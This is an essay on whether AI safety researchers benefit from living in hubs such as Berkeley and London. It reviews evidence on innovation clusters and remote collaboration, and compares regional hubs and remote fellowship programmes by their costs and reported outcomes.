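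Another commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that the calculation omits the risk of dying in a nuclear war or extreme pandemic. Someone who thinks living in a big city in a NATO country raises that risk by one percentage point a year, and who values their life at $10 million, should count $100,000 a year against living there, which would far exceed the rent. But this figure depends on the assumed one percentage point, and the argument applies to any big city in NATO, whether or not it is a hub.

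### What researchers have measured

Economists and other researchers have tested parts of the case for hubs in other fields, mainly by counting patents, papers and ideas. They have much less evidence on whether people in a hub find jobs and grants more easily, which is a large part of what the commenters defended.

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors and found that they produced more patents when they moved to a city with many others in their field. The ten largest clusters in computer science held 69% of the country's inventors in that field. In the main estimate, an inventor's patents are proportional to cluster size raised to the power of 0.0676, so a cluster twice as large goes with about 5% more patents, and one ten times as large with about 17% more. To reach the 13% in the illustration, someone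 would have to move to a cluster about six times as large. A move to Berkeley from a city with a handful of colleagues would easily meet that threshold, but a move from London probably would not.

Even these modest gains may not come from the clusters. Perhaps inventors who were about to do well tended to move to big clusters, or a local subsidy both attracted inventors and raised their output. Moretti used two tests to rule out such explanations, and Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found serious errors in both. The first test was meant to compare inventors before and after they moved, but the model did not use the change in cluster size that a move brings. Wiebe corrected this and found no effect. The second test predicted a cluster's growth from the number of inventors in other cities. The data had not been sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figure from another's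 instead of comparing successive figures for the same city. After Wiebe fixed this, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's article, has accepted the comment. The correlation still holds, but the comment removes most of the reason to call it causal. The data may misrecord some moves, which would hide a real effect, so the comment does not prove that clusters have none. In the post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe adds that a better treatment of patents with no citations reverses another finding, so that patents from larger clusters are of lower quality as measured by citations. Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend the article because it was the grantmaker's main evidence on technology clusters for funding housing policy.

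A newer study, Murata and Nakajima's *Marshall meets Bartik* (2026), has a better way of separating cause from selection. It looked at 9,178 moves between American commuting zones from 1977 to 2009 by top inventors, defined as the most productive 5% over the previous ten years. Some of these people move because states tax high earners differently, so the researchers used tax rates to predict how many would arrive in each zone and studied only the predicted part of the flow. They assume that a tax rise in New Jersey may send some inventors to Silicon Valley but doesn't directly affect how many patents inventors file there. One more arrival raised patenting by local inventors by 6%, and by 4% among those who had no employer or earlier patent in common with the newcomer.

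This is the best evidence here that people learn from neighbours they don't work with. It also reveals a gap in the break-even sum, which omits any benefit to the people already there. But the average zone received a top inventor about once every two and a half years, while the zone containing San Francisco and Oakland received about 17 a year. A gain of 6% per arrival could hardly continue at that pace. The result may be a better argument for sending one excellent researcher to a small city than for adding another to Berkeley. Being nearby may also help less in safety research, since so much of it is online.

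Distance seems to matter for collaboration too, though less than the raw figures suggest. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They scored each paper by how later work cites it:

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The study calls a paper disruptive if its score is above zero, which means that later researchers mostly treat it as a new starting point. The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Controlling for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors narrowed the gap to less than one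 percentage point, with 20.4% for teams in one city and 19.5% for remote teams. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average in their first five years.

The findings on how teams divide their work are more worrying for a newcomer. Lin and colleagues examined 89,575 author contribution statements. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when their team was in one city and 51% when it was not. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation counts conceived the work together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In teams that shared a city, the citation gap had almost no effect. A fellow working remotely with a famous mentor is in a similar position, and may end up running the mentor's experiments without learning how to choose a question. A remote programme could try to prevent this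 by requiring fellows to propose their own projects. The pattern is only a correlation, since teams choose whether to work remotely.

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav removed that problem by assigning people at random. They first asked teams in a laboratory to invent uses for frisbees and bubble wrap, half meeting in person and half by video (Andrews 2022, *Thinking Inside the Box*). The in-person teams produced 15 to 20% more ideas. They then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, who were proposing real products. Those meeting in person had about 15% more ideas, which were also more original and more varied. People on a video call keep their eyes on the screen, which Brucks and Levav think narrows their thinking.

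The video teams were at least as good at picking the best idea. Scientific American reported that in the company experiment, the idea each pair finally submitted was equally good whether they had met in person or by video. Safety researchers also need to think of new questions, so the advantage of meeting in person to generate ideas probably carries over to them. But the experiments compared single meetings, and people can meet in person without living in the same city. A researcher in Sheffield could take the train to London when a project is starting and do most of the later work by video. A researcher in Melbourne would need a day's flight each way to attend the same meeting.

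## Remote programmes and regional hubs as alternatives

Some people who cannot move to an existing hub might do good work if they had colleagues nearby. A writer on LessWrong has proposed opening regional hubs for them, each a shared office with a local AI safety community around it. Others have built programmes that run online or in cheaper cities.

### The proposal for more hubs

The proposed office would house new organisations as they grew, along with independent researchers, academics, promising students and people working remotely for employers elsewhere. The local university group could use it too, and the staff would run events for the city.

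The writer expects the office to help mid-career professionals in particular. Many safety jobs require or strongly favour moving, which is harder for someone with an established life in a city than for a recent graduate. Would-be founders have the same difficulty. If the office helped them start organisations, they could hire other people who were unable to leave.

An effective altruism office in Amsterdam helped two researchers found Timaeus, a safety research group. Stan van Wingerden and Jesse Hoogland first met in a hub, at a conference in London. Hoogland then came to Amsterdam, where they used the office to work together and discuss founding the group. Van Wingerden says the office played a major role.

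One proposal uses a map of North American tech workers to identify Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with plenty of talent but no AI safety office. According to the proposal, Toronto already has a suitable office, so a programmer there could do Anthropic's fellowship without working alone at home. The list covers only North America, so it doesn't help engineers in places such as Bengaluru.

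The writer also raises four objections. Anyone able to set up a good hub could be doing something else valuable. An office needs a community to fill it, but that community may not grow without one. Offices are expensive, although the writer thinks the field has enough money. And a new hub may keep people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington, where they would have achieved more.

A simple model helps to test the last of these. Suppose a new hub brings in *a* people who would otherwise not have worked on AI safety, and keeps *b* people who would otherwise have moved to Berkeley. Running it takes *m* organisers, who could have done equally useful work elsewhere. If a person does one unit of work a year in the new hub and 1 + *g* in Berkeley, the hub is worth opening when

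*a* > *b* × *g* + *m*.

Suppose a hub has two organisers and six members who would otherwise have moved to Berkeley. Moretti's correlation, in which a cluster ten times as large goes with 17% more patents, would make *g* 0.17, so the hub would have to bring in about three people. Two would make up for the organisers' time, and one for what the six would have gained in Berkeley. With the tenfold gain that Austin thought possible, *g* is 9 and the hub would need to bring in more than 56. The model leaves out what the six would have taught others in Berkeley, and it assumes that newcomers are as good as the people who would have moved. But unless the gains from moving are large, the organisers' time is a more serious objection to a new hub than the gains its members miss by staying.

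There is some evidence that Atlanta, one of the listed cities, has people to fill an office. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group there placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in a single academic year. If most of those roles were in other cities, though, the people most likely to use an Atlanta office would have left.

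### Groups that lost their members

Older regional groups in the rationality community had this trouble. The community is made up of people around LessWrong who try to reason better, many of whom worry about AI. In 2018 an organiser in Vancouver collected the groups' stories in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*.

Seattle's group lost at least half a dozen members, including some of its organisers, to Berkeley in less than two years, after AI safety became more mainstream and Berkeley's organisations had more money. Its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year. The group recovered by merging with the local effective altruists, but people kept leaving. Melbourne, which had built what the organiser considered the strongest community outside the Bay Area, lost a whole generation of leaders at once and survived. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that New York's group had collapsed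 for years, and that it later almost lost its only meeting space when two vital members left.

Vancouver's group declined even though immigration rules kept most of its members in Canada. Some members came home from Berkeley convinced that nothing like it could exist in Vancouver, and their friends came to agree. One commenter replied that people in Berkeley felt the same slump after an intense workshop there. The Vancouver group revived after members read about Berkeley's problems and began to focus on developing their own community. So part of the damage came from people's low expectations of their own city, which an office alone might not change.

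By 2022 the same organiser had changed their mind about much of this. In *Changes in Community Dynamics*, the organiser thought resentment had faded because more people accepted concentration in the Bay Area as a downside of working quickly on AI. Effective altruism was by then drawing people there from around the world. The organiser still feared that the hubs would hire local organisers faster than groups could replace them, and that the supply of recruits would then run out. The Centre for Effective Altruism even advertised its grants for community builders as good preparation for other jobs.

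A commenter in Philadelphia had become less sure that such losses matter, because the few ambitious people there did not seem to be doing much for anyone else. Losing researchers who keep to themselves may well matter little, but losing an organiser is more likely to matter, because the group also loses the newcomers that person would have recruited.

### What the alternatives cost and achieve

Remote programmes can reach people who have no local group. SPAR pairs participants with mentors for three-month projects. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or continue studying. AI Safety Camp also lasts three months and puts newcomers into online teams, each with a research lead. Apart Research begins with weekend hackathons, invites promising teams to develop their ideas for four to six weeks, and then takes a few people into a remote fellowship. *How Apart Research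 would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) gives Apart's costs and results.

Two in-person programmes outside the usual countries have also published results. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* is an organiser's account of one of an Apart hackathon's 17 local sites. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a fellowship on cooperation among AI systems and people. Its *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the cost of a place, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports the results.

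| | Format | Cost per participant | Selection | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Online, part-time, three months | Not given | Over 500 places for 6,000 applicants | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs, counting all its parent's programmes |
| AI Safety Camp | Online, three months | $600 to $3,000 | Not given | 5 to 10% become researchers who otherwise would not have |
| Apart fellowship | Online, four to six months | $5,000 | 105 fellows; over 5,000 people have joined the hackathons | 22 peer-reviewed papers; 30 job placements |
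| Bogotá hackathon | In person, one weekend | $104 | 179 applied, 33 came | 4 of 11 projects in the event's top tenth |
| Cape Town fellowship | In person, three months | $20,500 | About 1% of applicants | Research by 10 fellows, shown to over 80 guests |

The remote programmes are cheap largely because they pay participants little or nothing to live on. A 12-week MATS stipend is $19,200, almost as much as AI Safety South Africa's total spending on a fellow, including the stipend, housing, travel and staff. AI Safety Camp has offered team members $1,000 if they say it would help their work. SPAR's parent organisation was still only considering stipends for participants when it advertised for a Head of SPAR in 2026. An unpaid programme of ten hours a week suits a salaried programmer much better than someone who would have to give up paid work to do it.

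Remote programmes are also getting harder to enter. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8%, which is within the 3 to 10% range reported for selective full-time programmes. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker, so a strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than the totals suggest. Applying for more projects seems to help. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, though the second group may have been keener.

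AI Safety Camp has the most careful estimate of results. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) traced 101 people from three online editions and found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something other than their camp project. Eight of these had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. From this, the assessment estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

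With only eight cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The camp's organisers also commissioned the assessment, and the directors of the firm that produced it are camp alumni. But Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme, which the fellowships' own employment figures don't account for. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had changed. The result is decent evidence that people can enter the field without first living in a hub.

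Kairos and Apart have weaker evidence. Of the more than 1,000 people Kairos had trained, it identified about 80 who later took full-time jobs at core safety organisations. It believes a large fraction of them made the move mostly because of Kairos, but some would surely have found such jobs anyway. Apart's 30 placements include people who were hired largely because of a hackathon project, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for its 105 fellows.

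### Latin America, Africa and the national groups

The organiser in Bogotá was a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon. Most of the 33 participants had never done safety research, yet 25 of them submitted a report by the end of the weekend. The hub won two of the six top prizes, but Apart had reserved three of the six for Latin America. Four of the hub's projects ranked in the top tenth, which is a better measure of how it did against everyone else.

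The value of a local site is less clear from the wider results. The 17 hub cities produced 129 of the 216 projects (about 60%), including a little under half of those in the top tenth and about 70% of those in the top fifth. New Delhi had the most projects, 21, but none of them ranked in the top tenth, nor did any of Bengaluru's 14. Some teams listed under a hub city may have worked from home, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that attending a local site reliably led to better research.

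The organiser's time limited what was possible in Bogotá. The figure of $104 per person excludes the organiser's unpaid evenings and weekends, and the prizes and judging that Apart provided. People wanted to continue afterwards, but nobody was paid to help them. AI Safety México spread its organisers even more thinly by running sites in both Mérida and Guadalajara to reach people a single-city event would have missed.

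The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has the same problem on a larger scale. According to its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH has helped at least five members, including directors, into full-time safety jobs and 20 into outside programmes. It relies on 16 volunteers, and the directors have paid for part-time staff with their own donations. BAISH asked for $27,000 to fund one and a half senior posts for six months, about what the Lightcone Offices cost in a week. Its members started an in-person research fellowship, which took six people in 2025 and was due to take 15 in its second edition. BAISH lists the terms as $600 a month for 20 hours a week over six months.

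National groups in Europe are often thinly staffed. AI Safety Poland had only unpaid volunteers in 2026, one of whom had agreed to act as director half-time until the end of September. In Budapest, one of the first courses had 13 applicants, of whom ten started and seven finished, according to *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety*. By 2025, AI Safety Hungary's online course also served people in other countries who had missed the deadline for BlueDot Impact, a larger course provider, or been rejected by it. A small group can therefore give people a second chance to take a course, even if few people in its own city sign up.

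The Cape Town fellowship had more money and much stronger applicants. Its ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India, China and Brazil, and worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. AI Safety South Africa chose the city partly because it is cheaper than Britain or America and partly because some researchers have trouble getting visas to those countries. The fellowship ended in April 2026, and the foundation's announcement describes the research but not the jobs fellows took afterwards.

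PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, held its summer 2026 fellowship in London and is running another in Cape Town for about 20 people until February 2027. It accepts applicants from every country, provides letters to support short-term visas, and pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation. The fellowship suits people who already have a research background. The fellows have each other for company, but they are far from most funders and employers.

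### Replacing the hubs or feeding them

So far, most of these programmes seem to prepare people for the hubs more than they replace the hubs. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship was designed to do this. It recruited worldwide and placed people in person for three to six months at organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the UK AI Security Institute in London. Fellows with visa delays were to work from a shared office in another AI safety hub while they waited. Applications closed in December 2024, and no later call or results seem to be public, so the fellowship may no longer run.

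Clay found 13 people who moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and nine who moved between AI Safety Camp and MATS. If no one is in both groups, they make up about a tenth of the MATS fellows in the data. The counts combine moves in both directions, although Holton regards MATS as a "next step" after the camp for many participants. The data leave out people who did only SPAR or the camp, so they cannot show what share of remote participants go on to a hub.

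One former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, said the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety but had mattered less than MATS, which is full-time and in person. The camp continued after that post, and in early 2026 it was raising up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its 12th edition.

Some people find work without moving to a hub. BAISH members have taken jobs at the remote-first organisation Apart, and one of the camp alumni Holton and Yagudin describe was doing a PhD in Bristol. Others went to Redwood Research in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London. Programmes can move too. Pivotal grew out of a Swiss group and now brings most of its fellows to a hub.

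Employers also pay people more for living in the hubs. Kairos, which describes itself as remote-first with a centre of gravity in the Bay Area, offers senior staff up to $270,000 there, against a normal maximum of $195,000. The field can also spread out geographically and still depend as heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has granted Kairos $50 million over two years, and has also supported the fellowship in Buenos Aires and AI Safety South Africa.

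### A short stay, then work from home

Several organisations combine in-person and remote work, including MATS through its remote extensions. A part-time programme in Cambridge, England, brought its 2026 participants together for one week and had them work remotely for the next eight to ten weeks. A parent in Manchester could arrange childcare for one week much more easily than for 12. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps, each for people who live in or near the host region.

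Kairos built its largest programme online, but it now considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to start working on it full-time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Its view of workshops is an organiser's judgement and not a measured comparison, but it fits the experiments in which people produced more ideas when they met in person.

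A longer stay can be somewhere cheaper. A residence in England that advertises a *Grantee Residency* houses 15 to 20 people working on AI safety and other large-scale risks. Residents pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food. They come for six weeks initially and can stay for up to a year. The maximum price is about what Jo_ spent on top of normal living costs to be in San Francisco. Residents get company and time to work, though probably fewer chance meetings with employers.

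The mixed model could also help the regional groups, because fellows who go home can teach newcomers and organise events. Vancouver's group declined after its members came home from Berkeley, but they had no funded work at home, whereas a MATS fellow on a remote extension has a stipend, a project and a mentor for at least six months.
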